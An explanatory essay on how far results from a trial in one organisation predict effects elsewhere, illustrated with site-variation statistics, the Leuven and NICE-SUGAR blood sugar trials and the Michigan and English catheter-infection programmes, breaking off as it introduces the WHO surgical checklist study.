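# From one organisation to an industry: what a single-organisation trial predicts, and how to read AI labs' internal safety trials

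## What a trial in one organisation measures

One organisation often tries a new way of working before others adopt it. A hospital changes a routine on its own wards, or a firm changes how its teams work, and measures what happens. Regulators, industry bodies and competitors then use the result to predict what the same change would do elsewhere. Statisticians, economists and philosophers of science have studied how well such predictions hold, mostly with evidence from medicine, schooling and aid programmes. The same question now applies to AI labs, which try safety measures on their own models and staff first.

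Suppose an insurance firm has 60 teams that settle claims. In 30 of them, chosen at random, a second clerk checks every payment before it goes out. The other 30 continue with usual practice, which means whatever a comparison group does without the new practice. After six months, the teams with the second check make 20 fewer errors per 1,000 claims than the others. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in such an estimate, is 2, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 to 24. The effect is large and the estimate is precise. The regulator is considering making the check compulsory for all 300 insurers in the country and wants to know how many errors that would prevent.

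Internal validity is whether a trial correctly measures the effect of the practice in the place where it was run. Random assignment helps because both groups of teams experience the same background trend (the change in the outcome that would have happened without the practice). External validity is whether the effect also holds in other places, with other people or at other times. A site is one organisation or unit in which someone tries a practice, such as a hospital, a firm or an AI lab. The target population is the set of organisations the reader wants a prediction about. The insurer's trial has one site, and the regulator's target population has 300. *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity* sets out the proof on which randomised trials rest, which directly establishes only the average effect in the study population.

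### Effects that differ from site to site

The usual statistical model for this situation has two lines. Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses*, write it for a collection of studies, and it applies equally to a collection of sites:

- true effect at site j ~ Normal(mu, tau²)
- estimate at site j ~ Normal(true effect at site j, s²)

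Mu is the average true effect across the target population. Tau is the standard deviation of the true effects across sites. The standard error of the trial at one site is s. If the true effects are roughly normally distributed, about two thirds of sites have a true effect within one tau of mu, and about 95% within two.

Suppose that across the 300 insurers mu is 12 errors avoided per 1,000 claims and tau is 8. Two thirds of the firms would then avoid between 4 and 20 errors per 1,000 claims. In about one firm in fifteen the check would add errors, perhaps because the first clerk becomes careless knowing that someone else will check the work. The trial firm, with its effect of 20, is a somewhat favourable case. Its interval of 16 to 24 is correct for that firm but does not contain the industry average of 12.

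The firm could not have learned this from its own data. The standard error comes from differences between teams inside the firm, while tau comes from differences between firms, which a trial in one firm cannot measure. If tau had been 1 and mu 20, the firm could have published the same figures. Readers make a similar mistake with pooled results from many studies. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* points out that some take the confidence interval as a measure of how much effects vary, when it shows only how precisely the researchers know the mean.

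A tau this large relative to mu is plausible. Chatfield and colleagues reanalysed 13 randomised trials of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, in which vaccination roughly halved the risk on average. If the average is set at exactly half, their estimate of the variation implies that 95% of true effects lie between an 84% cut in risk and a 53% increase. Tau is also hard to estimate precisely. In another of their examples, 14 studies comparing people with eating disorders and healthy people on a timed task gave a tau of 0.15, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.49. *How Much Do the Effects of Education and Training Programs Vary* draws on 16 large multi-site trials of education and job training, and notes that researchers had studied the average effect well but its variation across sites much less.

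### Why more staff in the same firm do not help

A natural response to doubts about a trial is to run a bigger one. The error in using the firm's estimate as a guide to the industry average has two parts:

estimate − mu = (true effect at this firm − mu) + (estimate − true effect at this firm)

Bouyamourn (2026), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, splits the expected squared error in the same way, into a gap that depends on the choice of sites and a sampling error within them. If the firm is a random draw from the industry, the expected squared error is tau² + s². Ten times as many teams divide s by the square root of ten and leave tau where it was. With tau at 8:

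| Design | Standard error at each firm | Typical error about the industry average |
|---|---|---|
| One firm, 60 teams | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| One firm, 600 teams | 0.6 | 8.0 |
| Ten random firms, 6 teams each | 6.3 | 3.2 |

The tenfold expansion reduces the error by less than 3%. Spreading the original 60 teams across ten firms reduces it by more than half, although each firm's own estimate is then poor. A rival insurer estimating its own gain faces a larger error than the regulator, because its true effect also differs from the average. If it uses the trial firm's figure, its typical error is about 11.5.

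All of this assumes that firms are drawn at random, but firms that run trials have usually chosen to. If these volunteers differ systematically from other firms, their deviations from mu tend to go in the same direction, and averaging over ten volunteers does not remove that bias. Each volunteer's trial can still be internally valid, which is why Bouyamourn writes that the gap "cannot be diagnosed from the results of the experiment alone".

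### Five sources of difference

The industry's result can differ from the trial's for five reasons: which site ran the trial, who carried out the practice, what usual practice was, what later adopters actually do, and what changes when everybody adopts it. Researchers who study how programmes spread use the term "voltage effect" for the conjecture that effects shrink as a programme grows. Shrinkage may well be more common, but each of the five can also make the effect larger.

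Site selection bias is the error that arises when a practice works unusually well or badly at the sites that run the trial. According to a World Bank blog post, this typically happens when an agency runs its pilot where local staff are capable, and other places lack such staff. The post gives the example of a home energy programme in the United States that saved 1.7% of electricity at its first ten sites and 1.2% at the next 101. The bias can also be negative, because a firm keen enough to run a trial may already have adopted several other good practices, which leaves less for the new one to improve.

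A trial at a badly chosen site can be worse than no trial. In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) modelled which of hundreds of migration routes to use for testing a programme that helps migrant workers in South Asia send money home by phone. In their calculations, running the trials where they expected the largest effects and then assuming those effects everywhere could leave people worse off than running no further trials. Testing at a single site picked at random could also yield almost no benefit.

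The implementer is the body or staff that carries out the practice. After Tennessee's experiment with small classes gave good results, California cut class sizes statewide and had to hire many teachers without experience or full certification. *The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) cites research that found this hiring reduced the benefit. Later implementers can also be better than the first. A contractor that has set up the second check at fifty insurers will avoid mistakes that the trial firm's managers made while inventing it.

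A trial measures a difference, so the result depends as much on the comparison group as on the practice. *How Much Do Effects Vary Across Sites?* (Weiss, Bloom and colleagues, 2016) lists this contrast as one of three reasons why effects vary, along with the clients and the setting. An insurer whose software already catches most wrong payments will gain little from a second clerk. If the trial firm had such software, firms without it stand to gain more than the trial suggested. An anti-poverty programme that gave very poor households livestock, training and support had largely positive effects in five of the six countries in a joint trial. A separate trial in South India, where the control group had access to much the same benefits, did not reproduce those effects.

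Later adopters may also do something other than what the trial tested. Fidelity is how closely a later site follows what was done in the trial. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe Project Challenge, in which Tennessee gave its poorest school districts money to reduce class sizes. The average class went from 26 pupils to 25, and test scores did not improve. Because the districts hardly reduced class sizes, this result is not evidence against small classes. Issues in Science and Technology's *Will It Scale?* reports that the savings from smart thermostats failed to appear at scale because most customers undid the power-saving settings. Low fidelity need not be harmful. For example, an insurer that checks only the large payments may catch nearly all the costly errors and leave its clerks more time for each file.

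An industry-wide effect appears only when many organisations adopt a change, for example because they compete with one another. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright describe a case where such an effect turns a gain into a loss. In a trial, a new way of using fertiliser raises cocoa yields, and the farmers earn more because their extra cocoa is too little to move the price. When every cocoa farmer adopts the method, the price falls by a larger proportion than the harvest rises, because buyers do not want much more cocoa even when it is cheap. For illustration, if harvests rise by 10% and the price falls by 17%, farmers' takings fall by about 9%. With vaccination, the wider effect adds to the benefit, because each vaccinated person also protects others. Such effects shift mu for all sites at once, so trials at a hundred separate firms would miss them as long as the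 rest of the industry carried on as before.

### Two roles of committed staff

People who discount a trial because "the staff were enthusiastic" may mean either of two things, and they have different consequences.

Staff may try harder because they know someone is watching. In the insurance firm, clerks in the chosen teams might take more care over every claim during the six months, regardless of what the second clerk does. If this accounts for 8 of the 20 errors avoided, the true effect of the check is 12, and the published figure is wrong even for the trial firm. Researchers call this a Hawthorne effect, and it is a failure of internal validity. In its counterpart, the John Henry effect, the comparison group works harder to keep up, so the trial understates the benefit.

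Commitment can also be part of what makes the practice work. A second check prevents errors only if the second clerk reads the file. At a firm where clerks care about this, the full 20 may be real and may last for years. Discounting the trial firm's figure for enthusiasm would then be a mistake, because the figure is correct for that firm and is wrong as a prediction only for firms where the second clerk signs without reading. The regulator needs to find out how many of the 300 insurers have clerks who read the file, or what it would take to get them.

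To distinguish the effect of being watched from real commitment, the firm can give the comparison teams the same visits and attention, and keep counting errors, without announcing it, after the trial officially ends. An effect of being watched should then fade at the trial firm itself. The test is imperfect, since real commitment can also fade once a practice is no longer new.

### What prediction needs besides the trial

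The second role of staff illustrates a more general point. *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (Deaton and Cartwright) explains that a cause usually needs support factors, which are other conditions without which it has no effect. A trial shows that the practice is "capable of working somewhere", in a place that had the support factors. The average effect in a second place will be the same only if the support factors there have the same net effect on average. Tau is large where support factors differ a great deal between organisations.

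Their main example is cash transfers to poor families on condition that the children attend school. Of 29 estimates from a range of countries, all but four show the expected rise in attendance, and they range from −8 to +38 percentage points. Deaton and Cartwright think the payments work so widely because many countries meet the necessary conditions: parents want the money and don't object much to schooling, there is a school nearby with teachers in it, and the agency in charge cares about the families. Where there is no school, the payments cannot raise attendance, and we don't need another trial to know that. Repeated success is a weak substitute for knowing what the payments depend on. Deaton and Cartwright illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's chicken, which concluded from many mornings that the farmer's arrival meant food, but one morning he came and wrung its neck.

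For this reason they consider it unhelpful to ask whether a trial "has" external validity, as if the same effect either held elsewhere or did not. A trial can be useful for a place where the effect will be quite different, provided that one knows why it will differ. That knowledge is hard to get, and although a randomised trial can measure an effect without it, a prediction requires it. One standard method is to split the trial's participants into groups, measure the effect in each, and weight the groups to match the target population. The insurer could do this for experienced and inexperienced teams, but not for a condition that all its teams shared. None of the 60 teams worked under managers who thought the second check a waste of time, so reweighting the teams cannot show what the check would do in a firm with such managers.

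## Tight blood sugar control: one Belgian intensive care unit and the trials that followed

Critically ill people often have high blood sugar, even if they have never had diabetes. Doctors long thought this was a useful response to stress, because it supplies the nervous and immune systems with energy. In February 2000 a team in Leuven, Belgium, began testing whether it was harmful.

*Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients* (Van den Berghe, Wouters and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial of 1,548 adults on mechanical ventilation in one surgical intensive care unit. The researchers randomly assigned patients to two ways of using insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. In the tight-control group, staff aimed for a blood sugar of 80 to 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl), roughly a healthy person's fasting level. In the comparison group, they gave insulin only when blood sugar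 rose above 215 mg/dl, and then aimed for 180 to 200. In intensive care, 35 patients (4.6%) died in the tight-control group and 63 (8.0%) in the comparison group. The tight-control group also had 46% fewer bloodstream infections.

The team traced the benefit to patients who stayed more than five days, of whom 20.2% died with usual treatment and 10.6% with tight control. That comparison is weaker than the main one because nobody knows at admission who will stay that long, and the treatment can change who does. The long-stay patients in the two groups may therefore differ in ways other than their insulin treatment.

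### Recommendations ahead of the evidence

Professional bodies, including the American Association of Clinical Endocrinologists in 2007 and the American Diabetes Association in 2008, soon recommended tight control for intensive care in general. By then the Leuven team had repeated its trial in a medical intensive care unit, where most patients had not come from surgery. The American Thoracic Society's *Intensive insulin therapy* summarises that trial as finding no overall difference in deaths among its 1,200 patients. Van den Berghe (2008) still took a study of 1,600 mixed patients as confirmation from "real life" intensive care. That study was observational, so a background trend could account for its result.

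*Critical care nutrition and the legacy of Rinaldo Bellomo* describes Bellomo, an intensive care researcher in Melbourne, as one of several people who doubted from early on that a result from one centre would generalise.

How far hospitals followed the recommendations is less clear than later accounts suggest. Acute Care Testing's *Hyperglycemia in critical illness* describes tight control as quickly becoming a standard of care around the world. Surveys suggest otherwise. In *Glycaemic control in ICUs in large English hospitals*, 87% of the units had a blood sugar protocol, but only 26% used a target range similar to Leuven's. Nurses told the surveyors that a tight protocol was hard to achieve and could push blood sugar too low, and that many departments had recently relaxed theirs. None of the 49 units in *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* practised Leuven's version of tight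 control at any point in the study. Many hospitals, then, controlled blood sugar without following the trial closely, which may have spared some of their patients harm, given what later trials found.

### More deaths in 42 hospitals

NICE-SUGAR, the largest trial of tight control up to that time, ran from December 2004 to November 2008. Finfer, Chittock and colleagues reported it in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (2009). They randomly assigned 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals, most of them in Australia and New Zealand. The tight target was 81 to 108 mg/dl, close to Leuven's. In the comparison group, staff gave insulin when blood sugar exceeded 180 mg/dl and stopped it once the level fell below 144.

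In NICE-SUGAR, 27.5% of the tight-control group had died after 90 days, against 24.9% of the comparison group, a difference of 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 4.8). Tight control thus caused one extra death for every 38 patients, whereas in Leuven it had apparently saved one patient in 29. Severe hypoglycaemia, a blood sugar of 40 mg/dl or less, occurred in 6.8% of patients under tight control and 0.5% of the others.

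Leuven's patients were surgical, but that alone does not seem to explain its result. NICE-SUGAR included both surgical and medical patients, and tight control did not help the surgical ones. Their odds of death rose by 31%, against 7% for medical patients, although the difference between these two figures could be chance. Leuven's patients were also unusual in other ways. According to The Bottom Line's *Intensive Insulin Therapy*, an appraisal by intensive care doctors, 63% had come from heart surgery, and their median score on a standard scale of severity was 9. The average in NICE-SUGAR was 21.

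Guidelines then dropped the tight target. ICU Management & Practice (2011) counts seven "independent" studies that failed to reproduce the Leuven result, though one of the seven is Leuven's own trial in medical patients.

### Why the results differed

The best-supported explanation is feeding. Leuven's doctors gave patients 200 to 300 grams of glucose by vein on the day of admission, before moving them to other feeding. So much glucose raises blood sugar, and the comparison group received little insulin to bring it down. Tight control may have saved lives in Leuven largely by undoing harm from the unit's own feeding. A hospital that feeds patients less, and through a tube into the stomach, would have less harm to undo, but the danger of hypoglycaemia would remain.

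Randomisation could not reveal that the measured effect of insulin depended on feeding, because both groups in Leuven received the same feeding as part of the site's usual practice. This made the comparison fair, but it also meant that the trial had no data on what would happen without that feeding.

*Experimental and clinical evidences for glucose control in intensive care* compares the main trials and argues that infused glucose is the most important reason for their conflicting results. The first row below counts deaths in intensive care, while the other rows count deaths over longer periods.

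| Trial | Hospitals | Glucose by vein per day | Deaths, tight control | Deaths, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, surgical (2001) | One | 200–260 g after the first day | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Leuven, medical (2006) | One | about 200 g | 35.9% | 37.7% |
| VISEP (2008) | Several | 144 g | 39.7% | 35.4% |
| Glucontrol (2009) | Several | about 73 g | 23.3% | 19.4% |
| NICE-SUGAR (2009) | 42 | about 24 g | 27.5% | 24.9% |

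The NICE-SUGAR figure seems to leave out the glucose in intravenous feed. But even if all the calories the trial's patients received by vein came from glucose, the total would be under 80 grams.

Fewer patients died under tight control in the two trials that gave the most glucose. But both trials were from Leuven, so something else peculiar to that hospital could explain the pattern. VISEP, a trial in patients with severe sepsis, fits the glucose explanation poorly, since its patients received six times as much glucose as those in NICE-SUGAR and still tended to die more often under tight control. Leuven's medical trial supports the explanation only weakly. Its death rate was 1.8 percentage points lower under tight control, but the confidence interval runs from about 7 points lower to 4 points higher, which includes both the benefit found in 2001 and no benefit.

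A second explanation is the comparison group's target. Leuven let blood sugar in this group rise further than NICE-SUGAR did, so its patients had more to gain from tight control. Average morning levels were 103 and 153 mg/dl in Leuven's two groups, a gap of 50, and 118 and 145 in NICE-SUGAR's, a gap of 27. A smaller gap can explain a smaller benefit, but it hardly explains the extra deaths under tight control in NICE-SUGAR. If the risk of death first falls and then rises as average blood sugar goes up, one curve could fit both trials only if 145 were safer than 118 while 153 was much more dangerous than 103. The risk would then have to climb steeply in the 8 mg/dl between 145 and 153.

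Measurement and staffing may also matter. With a target just above the danger zone, an error of 25 mg/dl is serious. If a patient's true level is 60 and the meter shows 85, the nurse sees a patient on target and leaves the insulin running. Leuven's staff measured arterial blood with a single type of precise analyser, while NICE-SUGAR's hospitals used their usual equipment, including bedside meters. Critical Care Reviews' *Leuven 1* also describes nurses following a strict set of rules with help from a study physician. *Critique of normoglycemia in intensive care evaluation* concludes that the original trial was a "proof-of-concept", and that a unit should check whether its staff and equipment are up to the method before trying it.

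The hypoglycaemia figures do not fit this account well. About 5% of Leuven's surgical patients under tight control had severe hypoglycaemia, not far below the 6.8% in NICE-SUGAR. In Leuven's medical unit the figure was 18.7%, but deaths there did not rise. These rates are only a rough guide to skill because they depend partly on how often staff measure blood sugar. Still, if poor execution were the main cause of the extra deaths in NICE-SUGAR, we would expect a larger gap between it and Leuven in how often blood sugar fell dangerously low. Finfer and colleagues left open whether the harm came from lower blood sugar, the insulin, hypoglycaemia or something particular to their trial.

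Chance remains a possible explanation. The Leuven team had planned for 2,500 patients but stopped at the fourth interim check because the benefit had passed a preset threshold. Trials stopped this way overstate the benefit on average, because they tend to stop when luck has favoured the treatment. The Bottom Line gives the trial a fragility index of 7, meaning that the result would have lost statistical significance if seven more patients in the tight-control group had died, but considers a pure fluke very unlikely.

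The odds ratio is the odds of death under the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 means fewer deaths. It was 0.55 in Leuven and 1.14 in NICE-SUGAR. If the true effect were the same in both trials, chance would produce a gap this wide about once in a thousand times. This is a rough estimate, since the trials counted deaths over different periods, and it is too low because the Leuven trial stopped early. Luck probably enlarged the Leuven result, but it is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

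### The trial without early feeding

The Leuven group later tested tight control without early parenteral nutrition (feeding by vein). In *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU*, Gunst and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 9,230 patients in Belgian intensive care units, and neither group received parenteral nutrition for the first week. The comparison group received insulin only when blood sugar rose above 215 mg/dl, as in 2001. In the tight-control group, a computer program advised nurses on the dose. Severe hypoglycaemia was rare, affecting 1.0% of the tight-control group and 0.7% of the comparison group.

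Tight control made no difference to how long patients stayed in intensive care. After 90 days, 10.5% of the tight-control group and 10.1% of the comparison group had died. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.8 percentage points lower mortality with tight control to 1.6 points higher, which excludes a benefit of the size reported in 2001.

This result shows that tight control does not reduce deaths in hospitals that do not feed patients early by vein, even with expert staff and a good dosing program. The absence of harm also suggests that hypoglycaemia contributed to the deaths in NICE-SUGAR, though the patients and their care differed in other ways.

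It is still unclear why the 2001 trial succeeded. If tight control worked only because patients were fed early, a trial without early feeding should show no benefit. The same would happen if the 2001 result was mostly luck, so the 2023 result fits both explanations. Separating them would take a trial that randomised both feeding and insulin, giving four groups, to see whether tight control helps only the heavily fed patients. Such a trial is unlikely, because half the patients would receive a feeding regime that many doctors now think harmful.

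### Do single-centre trials usually overstate effects?

Leuven is a famous case partly because the reversal was so complete. *Single-center trials show larger treatment effects than multicenter trials* (Dechartres, Boutron and colleagues, 2011) tested whether single-centre trials usually show larger effects. It compared 223 single-centre trials with 198 multi-centre trials of the same treatments, drawn from 48 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. All the outcomes were binary, such as death or survival. The single-centre odds ratio divided by the multi-centre one averaged 0.73, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.83. If multi-centre trials of a treatment gave an odds ratio of 0.80, single-centre trials would typically give 0.58.

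The gap is even larger in Leuven's field. *Single-center trials tend to provide larger treatment effects than multicenter trials* (2013) reports a ratio of 0.64 (0.47 to 0.87) for death across 82 trials in patients with sepsis or shock. The gap is small for outcomes measured on a continuous scale, such as pain scores. Bafeta and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of single centre status on estimates of intervention effects in trials with continuous outcomes*, found that single-centre effects were larger by 0.09 standard deviations.

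Much of this could arise because single-centre trials tend to be small, and a small trial reaches statistical significance only if its estimate is large. Suppose a treatment's true odds ratio is 0.80 everywhere. A trial with a standard error of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale, the usual scale for odds ratios, is significant if its result is below 0.82. For a small trial with a standard error of 0.3, the result must be below 0.56. If journals mainly publish significant results, most small trials in print will exaggerate the benefit, even though the treatment works equally well at every site.

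Dechartres and colleagues tested for this. When they adjusted for sample size, the ratio rose from 0.73 to 0.85, and an adjustment meant to capture selective publication gave 0.83. On the logarithmic scale, trial size accounts for about half the gap. The rest could reflect real differences between sites, weaker methods that the adjustments missed, or both. According to the sepsis review, such biases seldom operate independently, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

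A later comparison, *Sensitivity subgroup analysis based on single-center vs. multi-center trial status* (2015), found no gap in binary outcomes between the two kinds of trial. It used only meta-analyses with a reasonable number of both kinds, and its ratio across 241 trials was 1.02, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.24. That interval excludes the unadjusted 0.73 of Dechartres and colleagues but includes their adjusted 0.85, so the two studies are compatible if the true gap is modest. For continuous outcomes, it found single-centre effects larger by 0.13 standard deviations, much as Bafeta and colleagues had.

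Differences between sites scatter single-centre results on both sides of the average, so they would not create an average gap without something else, such as site selection bias or selective publication. A ratio near 1 therefore does not show that sites are alike, because single-centre trials could be right on average and still mislead badly about particular hospitals.

This limits how much a standard discount can help. If a doctor in 2002 had known the sepsis review's ratio and used it to correct Leuven's odds ratio of 0.55, the result would have been about 0.86. That still predicts fewer deaths with tight control, but NICE-SUGAR found more. Asking how Leuven fed its patients would have helped more, because a hospital that fed its own patients differently could have seen that it would not be repeating the same comparison.

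## Hospital checklists: from enthusiastic units to compulsory use

Doctors disagreed about whether tight blood sugar control worked, but they largely agree on how to prevent catheter infections. The difficulty is getting staff to take the precautions every time. A central venous catheter is a tube that ends in a large vein near the heart, through which intensive care staff give drugs and fluids. If bacteria enter the blood along the tube, the infection can kill. Five precautions prevent most of the harm: washing hands, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, using full sterile drapes and clothing, avoiding the vein in the groin, and removing the catheter once the patient no longer needs it. Hospitals count infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day).

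### From one unit at Johns Hopkins to 103 in Michigan

*Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* (Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues, 2004) describes five years of work in a 16-bed surgical unit at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Doctors there had to visit eight places to collect the equipment for a sterile catheter insertion. Nurses watched 26 insertions without telling the doctors, and the doctors fully followed the guidelines in only 62% of them.

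The team made five changes. It trained staff from February 1999, put all the equipment on one cart in June 1999, and from June 2001 asked every day whether each catheter could come out. In November 2001 it gave nurses a checklist to fill in during insertions, and a month later it authorised them to stop a doctor who broke the rules. Nurses had to step in at 12 of the first 38 insertions. The infection rate fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days in the first quarter of 1998 to zero in the last quarter of 2002. Nurses used the checklist for only the last 14 months of that period, so it cannot explain any earlier improvement.

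For comparison, the researchers followed a heart surgery unit in the same hospital that received only the training. Its infection rate went from 5.7 to 1.6, a fall of 72%. But the unit had only about 870 catheter-days a quarter, so those rates represent about five infections in the first quarter and one or two in the last. Over all the quarters from early 1999, the researchers found no clear trend in the comparison unit, while the rate in the surgical unit fell by about 11% a quarter. Comparing only the first and last quarters would have made the training seem to have a large effect.

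The Hopkins researchers then worked with Michigan's hospital association on a statewide programme. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports results from 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days before the programme to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. A typical unit had about 500 catheter-days a quarter, so at a rate of 1.4 it would average 0.7 infections a quarter and have none about half the time by chance. A median of zero therefore doesn't show that the typical unit had eliminated these infections.

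The Michigan study had no comparison group. The researchers could not assign units at random, because every team wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date. Forty units were so keen that they began at once, without recording an infection rate from before the programme, and another eight did not report one. The missing rates probably did not create the result. After adjusting for hospital type and size, Pronovost and colleagues estimated that the infection rate fell by 66% across all units and by 85% in the 53 units that reported throughout.

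Site selection bias is a smaller worry here than in most trials where hospitals volunteer, since the participating units had 85% of the state's intensive care beds. Most of the hospitals that stayed out were small, and the programme worked slightly better in small hospitals. Several of the Baltimore researchers also designed the Michigan programme and coached the staff, so the implementer hardly changed between the two.

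A later programme took the Michigan method to more than 1,000 units in 44 American states. Its leaders reported in 2014 that the average infection rate fell from about 2.0 to 1.2, again without a comparison group. These units started at about a quarter of Michigan's initial rate. The samples differ, but the lower starting rate suggests that American hospitals had improved considerably before they joined.

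### How a background trend can pass for an effect

England's National Patient Safety Agency ran the Matching Michigan programme from April 2009 to March 2011. Nearly all the country's adult intensive care units joined, in four successive groups. The infection rate fell from 3.7 in the first group to 1.48 across all groups at the end, close to Michigan's 1.4.

| Programme | Units | Comparison | Rate before | Rate after |
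|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, 1998–2002 | 1 | One other unit in the hospital | 11.3 | 0 |
| Michigan, 2004–2005 | 103 | The same programme's earlier rates | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 44 US states | Over 1,000 | The same programme's earlier rates | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| England, 2009–2011 | 196 (adult) | Units waiting to join | 3.7 | 1.5 |

Infections fell by 60% during England's programme, a success by the before-and-after comparison used in Michigan. That comparison combines the programme's effect with any background trend. Suppose infection rates are falling by a quarter every year in all hospitals, for reasons unrelated to any programme. A hospital that starts at a rate of 4.0 and joins a useless programme will be at 2.25 after two years, and the programme will seem to have prevented 44% of its infections.

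A staggered start can reveal this. If the rate would have stayed at 4.0 without the programme, hospitals that join a year late should still be at 4.0 when they join, but if it is falling everywhere by a quarter a year, they will be at 3.0. In England, each new group joined at about the rate that the previous group had reached after its training. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that the waiting units were reducing their infections as fast as those already in the programme. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care also fell at the same rate, although the programme did not target them. AHRQ PSNet's *Matching Michigan*, a summary by the American agency that had largely funded the Michigan project, calls the result surprising and attributes the fall to a general trend.

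The English comparison may understate the programme's effect. Waiting units knew the programme was coming and could follow its advice early. Some may have tried harder to avoid looking bad when they joined, much like the John Henry effect in a trial's comparison group. If the programme's publicity helped to lower infections everywhere, the programme caused part of what looks like a background trend. The design cannot separate the effect of this publicity from that of pressure that would have existed anyway.

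Some of the 60% fall in England could also come from changes in what units recorded. In Michigan, infection-control specialists from outside the units reported the infections, while each English unit chose how to count them. A unit that takes fewer blood samples will find fewer infections. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a later report on national surveillance, notes that detection, diagnosis and reporting varied substantially during the programme.

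England's result also raises a doubt about Michigan's, because a background trend as steep as England's would have produced most of Michigan's 66% fall without the programme. Such a steep trend is unlikely in Michigan in 2004, because England's followed years of government pressure to reduce hospital infections, and Michigan's hospitals had not faced that pressure. Michigan's adjusted rate was also 38% lower within three months of the units making the changes, which is fast for a background trend.

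Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a trial that randomly assigned hospitals outside Michigan to the programme and found that those in it improved faster than the trend. They also cite a comparison of 95 Michigan hospitals with 364 others in the region, in which deaths in hospital fell more in Michigan but deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. The Michigan programme probably prevented infections, but the fall from 7.7 to 1.4 likely overstates how many.

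### More than a checklist

Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, tried to work out afterwards what had mattered besides the one-page checklist that popular accounts often credited for Michigan's result. In each unit, a doctor and a nurse led the work and talked with their counterparts at statewide workshops and on regular calls. Units saw how their infection rates compared with others', and none wanted to fall behind. Staff came to see infections as a problem they could solve themselves. The programme's leaders mostly relied on persuasion but occasionally threatened sanctions, which a Health Foundation summary calls using "hard edges".

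This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Nobody observed the Michigan units systematically while the programme ran, and one of the account's authors, Peter Pronovost, had led the programme. A simpler explanation is that better supplies caused most of the reduction in infections. When the programme began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. The organisers wrote to the chief executives, and six weeks later 56 hospitals stocked it. *Recipes for checklists and bundles* (Chopra and Shojania, 2012) points out that chlorhexidine and a full sterile drape can by themselves produce comparable reductions.

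The two explanations lead to different advice. If the supplies produced most of the benefit, a hospital could get most of it by changing which supplies it orders. If peer pressure and local leaders mattered more, the hospital would need those as well, and they are harder to obtain. England's result doesn't show which explanation is right, because English units already used chlorhexidine routinely and also lacked the regular contact that Michigan's units had with one another. Both explanations therefore predict that the programme would add little there.

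### How English staff received the programme

While Matching Michigan was running, Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which were taking part, and interviewed 98 staff. They found that the programme had transformed one unit, boosted existing efforts in five, and changed little in 11. The researchers based these categories on what staff credited to the programme and did not audit compliance. One of the four authors, Julian Bion, had been the programme's senior clinical lead, which makes the unflattering findings more credible.

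England copied most of Michigan's materials, so fidelity was fairly high on paper, but much of the organisation around them was different. Michigan's units all met every six months, usually overnight, while each English group had two training events of a day or less and did not meet again. Few people joined the online sessions, and the organisers abandoned the telephone conferences. As a result, staff had little idea what other units were doing and mostly assumed their own practice was normal, so the peer pressure that may have worked in Michigan could hardly develop.

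Units also differed in how they used the checklist. Only eight of the 17 understood that it was a prompt to fill in during the insertion. Others treated it as a record to complete afterwards. Only two consistently used it as intended. A count of completed forms would not have shown this difference, because a form filled in afterwards looks the same as one that a nurse used to stop a mistake.

Many staff saw the programme as one more order from the government. Hospitals had faced years of infection targets, with harsh consequences for missing them, and some clinicians suspected that officials would use the new data to shame them. One consultant complained that the programme was "dumped on top of us from above". In another unit, someone crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

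The resentment had some basis. The recommended precautions had been official policy since 2007, and one consultant thought the only new requirement was to wear a hat. In any given month, almost two thirds of units reported no infections. Usual practice was already close to what Matching Michigan recommended, so even eager staff in many units would have had little to gain. Other units did have room to improve but dismissed their high infection rates as bad data.

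In the transformed unit, by contrast, earlier attempts to improve had failed. Staff learned from the new data that their infection rate was much worse than they had thought. A young consultant built an alliance of doctors and nurses. He had senior nurses watch insertions, including those by consultants, so that junior staff could see that the rules applied to everyone. Staff regarded the programme as their own, although it came from the same government agency.

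Keen leaders in the boosted units even found the central mandate useful, because it helped them obtain resources and tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory. Pressure from above thus had opposite effects depending on whether a unit had such a leader. This matters for prediction because a national average combines units where a mandate supports a local leader with units where staff merely comply.

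### The surgical checklist: eight hospitals, then all of Ontario

Catheter programmes combined a checklist with training, equipment and feedback, so it is hard to tell how much the checklist contributed. A second practice centred on the checklist itself. Surgical teams go through the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist aloud, covering details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. In a study of eight hospitals around the world, Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that complications fell from 11.0% before the checklist was introduced to 7.0% afterwards, and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%. Like the Michigan study, this one compared results before and after the change, at sites that knew they were being studied.

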